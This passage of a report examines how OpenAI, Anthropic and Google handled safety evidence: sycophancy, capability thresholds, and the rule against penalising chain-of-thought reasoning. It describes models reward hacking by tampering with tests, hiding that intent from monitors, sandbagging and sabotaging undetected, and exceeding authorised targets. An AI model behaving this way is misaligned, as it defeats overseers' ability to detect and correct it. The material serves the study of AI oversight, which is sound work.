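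Lawsuits may eventually produce better evidence. Raine's parents sued in August 2025, and by November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death cases. In June 2026 a group of state attorneys general demanded records on, among other things, how the company keeps users engaged and why its models are sycophantic (Ynetnews, *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*). Florida sued the same month, alleging that sycophancy was a designed feature of GPT-4o, according to PPC Land. Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026. They cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency, an argument that other plaintiffs have used against social media companies (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied in a statement that no system is perfect and that it has built age-specific protections which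 many other AI products lack (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

These are allegations, and neither inside account fully supports the claim about design for HH. OpenAI chose to train on user approval, but nobody has reported that anyone there wanted a flattering model, and the team in charge of the model's tone objected to one. The claim is stronger for GG, which OpenAI restored when its chief executive already thought it was too sycophantic.

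### A missing test, or two logics

OpenAI's main conclusion from the HH episode was that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy. This conclusion attributes the episode to uncertainty, in that the company had to weigh a precise measurement against a few people's unease and trusted the measurement. Later work supports this reading. Once staff could measure sycophancy and emotional reliance, they greatly reduced both, with no sign of resistance from the product side.

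The missing test may not be the whole explanation. OpenAI decided over a single weekend to withdraw HH, still without a test for sycophancy. It relied on early signs from usage and on user feedback, much of which said that the chatbot was too flattering. The Model Behavior team had said roughly the same before the launch. Thousands of complaints are better evidence than the opinions of a handful of testers, and public ridicule gave OpenAI another reason to withdraw HH, so a leader who weighed only costs and probabilities might have changed course too. But OpenAI was evidently able to act on users' judgement without a metric to support it.

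The other reason is that somebody had to decide which tests to build. OpenAI hired a firm to measure its audience in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. It first studied its users' emotional attachment in the autumn of 2024 and added a test for attachment to its release process a year later. Sycophancy was a known risk, a rival had been testing for it since 2022, and testing for it is not expensive. Thornton and Ocasio include material practices in a logic, and a company's choice of what to measure is exactly that sort of practice. The gap in the tests may therefore result from the product logic, in which case it can't be an alternative explanation.

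The episode, however, fits badly with the idea that safety researchers and product staff work under different logics. The people who objected to HH were designers who looked after the product's personality, not safety researchers, and over the years they had helped to make ChatGPT warmer. HH had passed the safety evaluations, and neither account mentions an objection from the safety teams. The disagreement was between two kinds of evidence about a product, and the rule for settling it put the burden of proof on the people with doubts. Self-interest explains much of the rest. OpenAI changed a system prompt overnight and went back one version within days, but it would not go back two because it would have lost gains in maths and coding.

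The Slack channel could help decide between these readings, if a court ever obtains it. If the people who approved HH had read that the testers thought it sycophantic, they would have known that the model had a fault the Model Spec discouraged, and launched it because users liked it. A missing test would then be a poor excuse. If they heard only that the model felt slightly off, the company more likely failed in how it passed the warning on.

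## Anthropic's capability thresholds and the release of its strongest models

When OpenAI's testers thought that HH felt slightly off, the company had no test for the fault and no rule for how much weight to give their doubts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had tried to settle both matters in advance for much more serious dangers. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised specific safeguards once its models became capable of specific kinds of harm. This is a threshold commitment, and OpenAI later made a similar one in its Preparedness Framework.

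### From a test score to a safeguard

Anthropic first names a dangerous capability, preferably before any of its models has it. Since nobody can try out the capability itself, staff then choose tests that stand in for it and decide which scores would be worrying. They test each new model, and if it reaches one of those scores, the company must add safeguards before releasing it.

One capability threshold in Anthropic's policy was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model below that threshold needed only AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, while a model above it needed ASL-3, which adds stronger defences against misuse and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief with the weights could run the model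 without Anthropic's safeguards.

When Anthropic first used ASL-3, it explained that the policy's higher standard applies even if the company has "not yet determined" that a model is far enough below the threshold. Inconclusive data about a model therefore count in favour of caution, whereas inconclusive data about Challenger's O-rings counted in favour of launching when the decision was made the night before the launch. Placing the burden of proof on the case for release is characteristic of a safety logic. The rule also sets that burden before anyone knows which product it will affect, so nobody has to win an argument about it in the week of a launch.

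Anthropic could still sell a model that crossed the threshold, but only after the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. How long the rule delayed a release therefore depended largely on how early the company started building those safeguards.

### The tests on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, under ASL-3, and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the tests behind both decisions but omits some thresholds and results that the company considered too sensitive to publish.

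In the main biological trial, outside contractors in groups of 8 to 10 had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The average score was 25% without Claude, 42% with Sonnet 4 (1.70 times as high), and 63% with Opus 4 (2.53 times as high). Every participant still made critical errors.

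In its threat analysis, Anthropic had set the acceptable range at 2.8 times or less, and significant additional risk at 5 times or more. Opus 4's 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided it was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible, because a ratio measured on groups this small is imprecise. Both averages had a margin of ±13 percentage points, and even if this describes the spread between participants, the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8.

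The trial could clear a model or leave the question open, but it could not show that a model had crossed the upper line, a fivefold improvement. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold improvement. It would also have been a gain of only 75 percentage points, short of the 80 that Anthropic set as an alternative criterion.

The other tests pointed in different directions.

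| Test | Line that Anthropic set | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a biological weapon | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant extra risk from 5× | 2.53× |
| Long virology tasks that the model carries out with software tools | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% on one task, 72% on the other |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 |
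| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line |
| Designing DNA that gene-synthesis companies would fail to flag | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Never both workable and evasive |
| Three days of questioning by biosecurity specialists | No fixed line, only a written judgement | Substantially more risk at some steps |

Opus 4's test results were mixed, so someone had to weigh them. The model scored above the upper threshold on one virology task but did slightly worse than its predecessors on the weapons questions. On the questions with images, even the older Sonnet 3.7 scored above the experts, and Anthropic had released that model under ASL-2. Expert impressions were also part of the evidence. Several outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. OpenAI had overruled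 a similar impression a month earlier. Anthropic cited its testers' impression as a reason for caution, but it also had scores that pointed the same way, so the case doesn't show that the impression alone would have been enough.

The decision on Sonnet 4 involved more discretion. The model scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, in the middle zone where the danger was neither ruled in nor ruled out. Anthropic had treated being unable to rule out the danger as a reason to put Opus 4 under ASL-3, but it kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, noting that the scores were below the upper line. Anthropic also had other grounds for ASL-2. Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 about as dangerous as Sonnet 3.7, and its result in the planning trial was well under 2.8. But that trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one.

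### Who decided, and what it cost

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran the evaluations and wrote a report, and the Alignment Stress Testing team wrote a critical review of it. Both documents went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who together decided which safety level the model needed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that has a say in who sits on the board, also received the scores. As a precaution, staff compiled the highest score any version of the model had reached during training. Safety staff therefore controlled the evidence and could formally escalate concerns, but two executives made the decision, and one of them was also responsible for the company's revenue.

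Those executives had settled much of the matter before the tests were finished. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Sonnet 3.7 had shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. After that launch, the company decided to put its next top model under stronger protections whether or not tests showed they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready in time and expected to need practice with them. So the most influential finding was probably the trend in an older model's scores, which led engineers to build safeguards before anyone knew how Opus 4 would do. A threshold ought to prompt this kind of early preparation, which also kept the burden of compliance low, and nobody has reported that the rule delayed Opus 4.

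The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' prompts and Claude's answers in real time and block material related to biological weapons. Staff wrote descriptions of forbidden, borderline and permitted uses, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences. Anthropic also set up slower monitoring of past conversations and paid outsiders who reported jailbreaks. To protect the model's weights, it added more than 100 security controls. A second person had to approve each employee's access, and the company began limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes the weights harder to steal unnoticed because they are a very large file.

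This had little effect on users. The classifiers sometimes blocked legitimate questions, but Anthropic expected that to affect only a narrow range of traffic, and it described the extra computing required as moderate. Vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic had anticipated in the policy that 5–10% of employees would need to work on security, and it counted 5.2%, including people in "security-adjacent" roles.

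### The footnote of 14 May 2025

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by changing a footnote in its policy. The standard requires the company to protect model weights from various thieves, including some employees. The earlier wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning roughly skilled spies on the staff. The new wording excluded every "sophisticated insider", defined as anyone who had access to systems that process the weights or could request it temporarily. Anthropic could therefore meet the standard without being able to stop the employees best placed to steal the weights.

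In its public log of revisions, Anthropic called the change minor. Whether it was minor depends on how many employees could get such access. Some of the new controls, such as approval by a second person, would also hinder an insider, and it is hard for any company to stop a trusted engineer who has legitimate access. But the change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it for the first time. Anthropic had little reason to hurry unless it would have failed under the old wording, in which case, without the footnote, it would have had to delay Opus 4 or break its policy.

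Anthropic had previously rewritten rules after failing to meet them. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. Some of its tests had also omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair for the three-day delay. It concluded that it needed both better compliance tracking and more flexibility.

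A third promise lapsed more quietly. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out contained no public definition of it. The criticism is only partly right. Two months before the release, Anthropic had added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, and it tested Opus 4 for that ability. It had therefore named the capabilities that would require more than ASL-3, but had not published a full standard for handling them.

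### Pausing becomes optional

The rule for unclear results became harder to follow as models improved. Another threshold concerned models that could speed up the development of stronger models by doing AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but conceded that ruling it out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

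Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old version as tying each capability level to the measures needed to keep risk acceptable, with a commitment to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

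Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version, has no such requirement. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from all its deployed models together. The policy puts Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry in a separate section, and an appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. *Section 2*, part of an outsider's summary of a later system card, notes that the new approach focuses less on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on overall risk. In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added that it would "remain free to take measures such as pausing the development of our AI systems", a freedom any company has without a policy.

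Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as the result of two years' experience, intended to reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. The person who led the rewrite, and who had pushed for it for about a year, gave a franker explanation in the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the company had led many people to believe that it was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it could not later abandon its commitments.

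Critics objected that the impression amounted to a promise. One of them, commenting under another copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that Anthropic's employees had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, but never about keeping it only if every other company did the same. This critic considered the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one a massive change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz read the new version as replacing hard commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. Mowshowitz still preferred that Anthropic drop the commitments openly rather than quietly break them later.

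The argument about competitors is serious, because if rivals carry on, one careful company that pauses might lose its influence while barely reducing the danger. But rivals were also racing in 2023, and a pause was always going to be expensive. A company makes such a commitment for the times when its product side has most to lose, and if the commitment depends on what competitors do, it is likely to be abandoned at those times.

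Anthropic strengthened oversight in the same months. It gave employees more ways to report suspected breaches, and in April it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Outsiders may now learn more about how Anthropic reasons than they could in 2025, even though the company has promised less about what it will do as a result of that reasoning.

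### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was far better than earlier models at attacking software. On a test that involved exploiting flaws in Firefox, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software, which was the costliest precaution it had yet taken with a finished model. According to *Overview*, from the same outside summary, Anthropic did this because of the model's hacking ability, and the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its capability thresholds, did not require it.

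The restriction on general sale lasted less than three months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic went from judging existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version. On 9 June, Anthropic launched a new model as Claude Fable 5, which everyone could buy, and as Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted and was for approved partners. Anthropic explained in the launch announcement that classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a rival model. When they detect one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

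This design lowers *C*, the cost of acting on a finding, in the inequality *p* × *H* > *C*. A company that can leave out the dangerous part of a model for most customers loses only the sales that depended on that part, rather than all the revenue it would lose by withholding the model. Fewer than 5% of Fable sessions set off the classifiers. The design also lets Anthropic sell the dangerous abilities to vetted security firms and biologists.

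Fable's safeguards mainly burdened scientists. Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, partly because its new models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This ability helps people develop gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Fable therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model. Anthropic wrote that its priority had been to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from researchers.

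That sentence about priorities describes a hybrid logic fairly well. Commercial urgency determined when Anthropic released the product, and concern about misuse determined how much the product would refuse to do. If that concern had been only talk, the company probably would not have annoyed paying scientists by blocking so many harmless questions.

Other safeguards are harder to classify. The safeguard against copying may keep dangerous abilities from spreading to less scrupulous developers, but it also protects Anthropic from competitors. Readers found another ambiguous restriction in a passage of the June system card, quoted in a discussion of *System Card*. At launch, Anthropic deliberately made Fable less useful for building other advanced AI models, and unlike the other interventions, users could not see this one. Anthropic argued that recent models could accelerate their own development.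 The restriction makes sense if that is the danger, but it would also make sense for a company concerned only about market share.

A threshold commitment covers only the harms its writers thought to name, and dangers without a threshold got less attention in the design. In a corrected version of the June card, Anthropic acknowledged some regressions in how the model responded to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, but it still sold the model. OpenAI did much the same with its August update.

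Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models ended on 12 June, three days after the launch, following a United States government export-control directive. No Anthropic threshold had cut off access in this way. Anthropic later restored access.

Anthropic then relaxed several of the safeguards. An update in August cut biology requests sent to an older model by about 85%, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. With Fable 5.1, in September, Anthropic began to let ordinary users look for vulnerabilities in source code. In June it had announced that it would keep all traffic on these models for 30 days so that staff could look for attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that by November some business customers could continue to use the model without data retention until a new monitoring system was ready. Better classifiers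 block fewer harmless requests, so the looser rules on biology may mean only that the technology improved. The exception for business customers looks more like a concession to them, since their traffic goes without that monitoring in the meantime.

The November release kept the same structure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model and invites organisations working on security or biomedicine to apply for access to Mythos. The price fell by a fifth. Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific work and Mythos scored 75.3%, so most customers would hardly notice the difference.

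### Whether the thresholds bound anyone

The Opus 4 decision is the best evidence that a capability threshold can let safety findings constrain product decisions. Opus 4's result in the main trial was within Anthropic's own limit, but the company still added safeguards that cost money and blocked some legitimate work. To sell the model without them, an executive would have had to show that it was well below the threshold, which nobody could do.

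The revisions support a less flattering account, in which the policy bound Anthropic only while compliance was tolerable. The company met the ASL-3 standard after narrowing it, and dropped the duty to pause before it had ever stopped anything. Neither account explains Mythos Preview very well. Anthropic kept its best model off general sale when no rule required it to, so its leaders seem to have been persuaded by the evidence itself. Self-interest may have contributed, because a wave of break-ins carried out with Claude would have badly damaged the company, and the restricted model sold for more than twice the later price of Mythos 5. Perhaps the policy mostly recorded what Anthropic's leaders were already willing to do, in which case the safety staff's influence depends on who those leaders are.

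It has also become harder to tell where the thresholds lie. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a biological exercise from the November system card. Most participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, and graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the previous model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at identifying which ideas were new. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have met the threshold, since Anthropic had published numerical cutoffs of 2.8 and 5 in 2025.

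The threshold for AI research is a more demanding test of the two accounts. Splitting the product does not help here because the danger comes from what a model does inside Anthropic, and acting on it could mean slowing the company's own research. The third version of the policy set the threshold at AI that doubles the rate of progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists a further update to the threshold. In early November, the independent evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

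Mowshowitz called this gaslighting, which is too strong because METR's figure may not measure quite what Anthropic's threshold describes. But under the May 2025 rule, Anthropic would have had to show that it was well below a doubling to avoid stronger safeguards, and that would be hard with an estimate of 1.9 and a possible 3.

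## The rule against penalising a model's written reasoning

Anthropic found its promises hardest to keep when keeping them would have been expensive. The rule against penalising a model's written reasoning costs much less to follow. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In March 2025, OpenAI's researchers found that if training penalises a model for writing down a bad intention, the model may stop writing it down but continue the behaviour. The rule is therefore that developers should leave the reasoning out of the scoring used in training, however alarming it is. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all came to treat this as proper practice, and nobody has reported that product staff at any of them objected.

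### How a penalty can hide the problem

Developers train reasoning models with scores, as they did GPT-4o, but normally score only the result. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the reasoning can therefore contain things developers would penalise in an answer, including an intention to misbehave.

A model asked to repair a program so that it passes some tests may discover that it can tamper with the tests. Researchers call such tampering reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the job. Models that do it often write the plan in their reasoning, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack". A monitor, usually a second model that reads the reasoning, can then flag the attempt.

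Subtracting points whenever the monitor finds something can backfire. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.3 points on average, a hack earns 0.9, and the developer subtracts 0.5 if the reasoning mentions hacking. A hack that the model mentions then earns 0.4, which is still more than honest work earns, and a hack that it doesn't mention earns the full 0.9. Doubling the penalty would remove the reward for hacks the model mentions but leave the others at 0.9. Because training reinforces whatever scores best, the model can learn to leave hacking out of its reasoning without planning to deceive anyone.

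Baker and colleagues, all at OpenAI, tested the effect of penalising a model's reasoning in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, had GPT-4o read its reasoning, and made GPT-4o's verdict part of the training score. A little of this training helped. With more of it, the model still cheated often but no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning, so GPT-4o missed the cheating. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to give up some improvement in behaviour to keep the reasoning informative. They called this sacrifice a "monitorability tax".

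### From one laboratory to several companies

Four months later, a paper by Tomek Korbak, then at the UK AI Security Institute, Mikita Balesni, then at the safety laboratory Apollo Research, and roughly 40 co-authors turned the finding into a request to the whole industry. (Korbak and Balesni later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them in October 2026.) The co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, who wrote in their own names, not for their employers.

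Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why written reasoning might reveal misbehaviour. One is that models tend to reason in writing even when they don't have to, a habit that training could easily remove. The other is that hard tasks require it. Most current models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. A result worked out near the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down and reads it again, so a long chain of steps has to pass through the text at some point. This second reason is stronger, but it depends on the architecture, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will write down the steps that reveal misbehaviour.

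Korbak and colleagues asked developers to devise tests of how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. A developer that released a model built on a new architecture without readable reasoning might explain why in the system card. But Korbak and colleagues did not ask for an absolute ban on shaping the reasoning. They thought a developer might be right to do it if it greatly improved the model's behaviour and made the reasoning only slightly less readable.

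Some of this happened quickly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed easy-to-run measures of whether a model's reasoning is legible and covers the steps that matter. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* devoted 28 pages to the subject, including an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. In Thornton and Ocasio's terms, a material practice had changed as well as the vocabulary.

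A company could follow the simple rule and still make a model's reasoning less informative. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answers, so penalising the answers may alter the reasoning too. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes a harmless test of this, in which researchers penalised a model for using the word "detector" in its answer and checked whether the word also became rarer in its reasoning. As the title indicates, such spillover can happen.

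### Google's accidental penalty

Google supplied further evidence in October 2026. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not feed into any model that Google sells. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

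| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Frequency of words associated with hacking | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% in the first row refers to words, not to the share of hacks the model hid. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks. If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned hacks would have fallen from about 89 to 80. On that estimate, the model mostly kept admitting to hacks, but in fewer words, and the extra hacks were silent.

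In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scorer, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is the best reason to think the penalty caused the decline in such mentions in the other run, and it supports Baker and colleagues' result with a case that nobody designed to produce it. However, the comparison as quoted covers only what the model wrote. Models often learn more shortcuts as training goes on, so the penalty may have had nothing to do with the 26% rise. One small run also can't show how strong the effect would be in a large model, or on tasks hard enough that the model has to write its plan down.

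Dragan and Popa used the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Anthropic has had similar accidents with more at stake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least its second such incident. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general sale, so it had particular reason to want the model's reasoning to be trustworthy. These accidents don't look like decoupling, because there is no sign that anyone preferred to leave the gap between policy and practice alone. But they do show that following the rule takes some work, because someone has to check which of a training system's many scoring components can see the reasoning.

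### Why companies accepted it

The evidence for this rule came from a laboratory demonstration and an argument about more capable future models, and no customer had complained. A company following a product logic would be expected to discount such evidence. If companies systematically refused to act on evidence of this kind, the rule would probably have stalled.

The rule probably succeeded mostly because it was easy to follow. A company only had to leave a penalty on the reasoning out of training, so *C* was close to zero in the inequality *p* × *H* > *C*. The product side also had its own reason to agree, because a coding assistant that tampers with tests is a bad product, and engineers who can read why it did so will fix it sooner. Korbak and colleagues note that reading the reasoning also helps developers discover faulty tests. The rule was also easy to pass on, since an engineer can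 follow "don't score the reasoning" without settling how dangerous future models will be.

The authors' positions also helped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote both the Baker and the Korbak papers. Mark Chen, who became OpenAI's chief research officer, co-wrote the Korbak paper, as did Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, who was later one of the two people who announced Google's accident. The finding needed little escalation because some of its authors had authority over training.

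But working inside the company doesn't guarantee that researchers' findings are adopted quickly. Work on emotional reliance by OpenAI's own researchers took about a year to reach the release process. It required new tests and cast doubt on daily return as a measure of success, whereas the rule on reasoning didn't threaten anyone's metrics. The two cases also differ in their authors' seniority, so we can't tell whether adoption depended on how much each change required or on how much power its authors had. They do suggest that developers can adopt a claim from safety research without first turning it into a product metric, at least if hardly anyone has to give anything up.

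This gives some support to the idea of a safety profession that extends across rival companies. Employees of competitors publicly agreed on a standard for good work and later cited it in criticising their own mistakes. But the standard wasn't confined to safety staff, which is a problem for a two-logics account. Pachocki, a chief scientist responsible for making models more capable, had also signed it.

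### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used a new technique, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. The model runs some of its layers several times before it writes the next piece of text, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing anything down. Kahn (2026) explained in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that looped models are attractive because they can need much less computing power for each request, at a time when many businesses were complaining about the price of the best models.

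The worry about Astra was that a change of architecture could make the rule irrelevant, though nobody accused OpenAI of penalising the model's reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. His phrase overstates what the industry had agreed to, since Korbak and colleagues had only asked developers to think about such architectures and record their decisions. Several experts told Kahn that they were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent. They worried that if OpenAI made the technique normal, competitors might copy it and take it further, until no one could read their models' reasoning at all.

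Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring and would publish more about the architecture later. Other OpenAI researchers also criticised the report, and the company said it had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language guide to GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki said that the depth of computation in current leading models, including Astra, was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If OpenAI did turn down some efficiency for the sake of legibility, it made the kind of sacrifice a hybrid logic would produce, though outsiders can't tell how much it gave up.

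OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, stated that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

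Models' ability to shape their written reasoning on request changed especially fast. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described a test of this ability. It treated low scores as reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning will struggle to hide anything in it. Forkast reported from the system card that the score rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra, which was bad news by OpenAI's argument in March. Cheng reports that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro scores even higher, which nobody knew at its release because the test didn't yet exist.

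### Whether the architecture was to blame

Looping may not have caused the decline. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reported that Korbak, then still at the company, attributed it to the models' growing intelligence and not to changes in architecture. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, who is outside the company, reached a similar view, according to Wallstreetcn's translation of the article. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs less written reasoning. Raschka pointed out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a sibling of Sol, needs 80% more text than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable because it writes less.

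This argument is good on length but less convincing on what the text leaves out, which is what a monitor needs to know. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), co-written by Korbak and Pachocki, gave a more mixed answer. Some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing, as does ordinary progress in predicting text, and further training can make models better at controlling what they write. The researchers used indirect measures of monitorability that they admitted were imperfect, and they expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. Looping could therefore have contributed to Astra's decline, but avoiding it would not have kept the reasoning readable for long.

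### What OpenAI did about the decline

OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing mainly that the model behaved better. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI counted about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with Sol. That figure is weaker than it looks if the flags depended partly on reading the reasoning, because a model that writes down less will also set off fewer flags. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that avoids most of this problem by looking at what the model did. Faced with a difficult or impossible task, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is better evidence, though Astra's ability to underperform undetected on request makes any good test result a little less reassuring.

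The company also spent money on monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers use Astra with software tools, which takes considerable computing power. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described an internal system whose first layer is probes of the model's activations, the numbers inside it as it works, so OpenAI was no longer relying on written reasoning alone. The same document has a section on how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide, so OpenAI was evidently still following the original lesson from Baker and colleagues.

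In the system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". The card did not define that limit. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance and self-harm also lacked a defined limit. Without a number, each new decline can seem small enough to accept, as the damage to the O-rings did.

### If unreadable reasoning became much more profitable

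The narrow rule would probably survive. Penalising a model's written reasoning tends to produce a model that cheats without disclosing it, and no product manager wants that. A larger commercial reward for capability wouldn't change this much.

Keeping the reasoning readable is different, because a company gives up more by doing so as the gains from unreadable reasoning grow. Astra gives a rough idea of how large those gains might be. In OpenAI's measurements on a test of computer work, it scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, against 65.7% at about 75 minutes for Sol. Looping can account for only part of that improvement, and OpenAI has not isolated its effect. Still, a company would find it hard to refuse a technique that accounted for even a modest share while its rivals were free to adopt it. Anthropic gave up its duty to pause for a similar reason. Pachocki recognised the danger and,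 according to Wallstreetcn, wanted to avoid a race towards models that nobody can monitor, fearing that confused reporting might start one.

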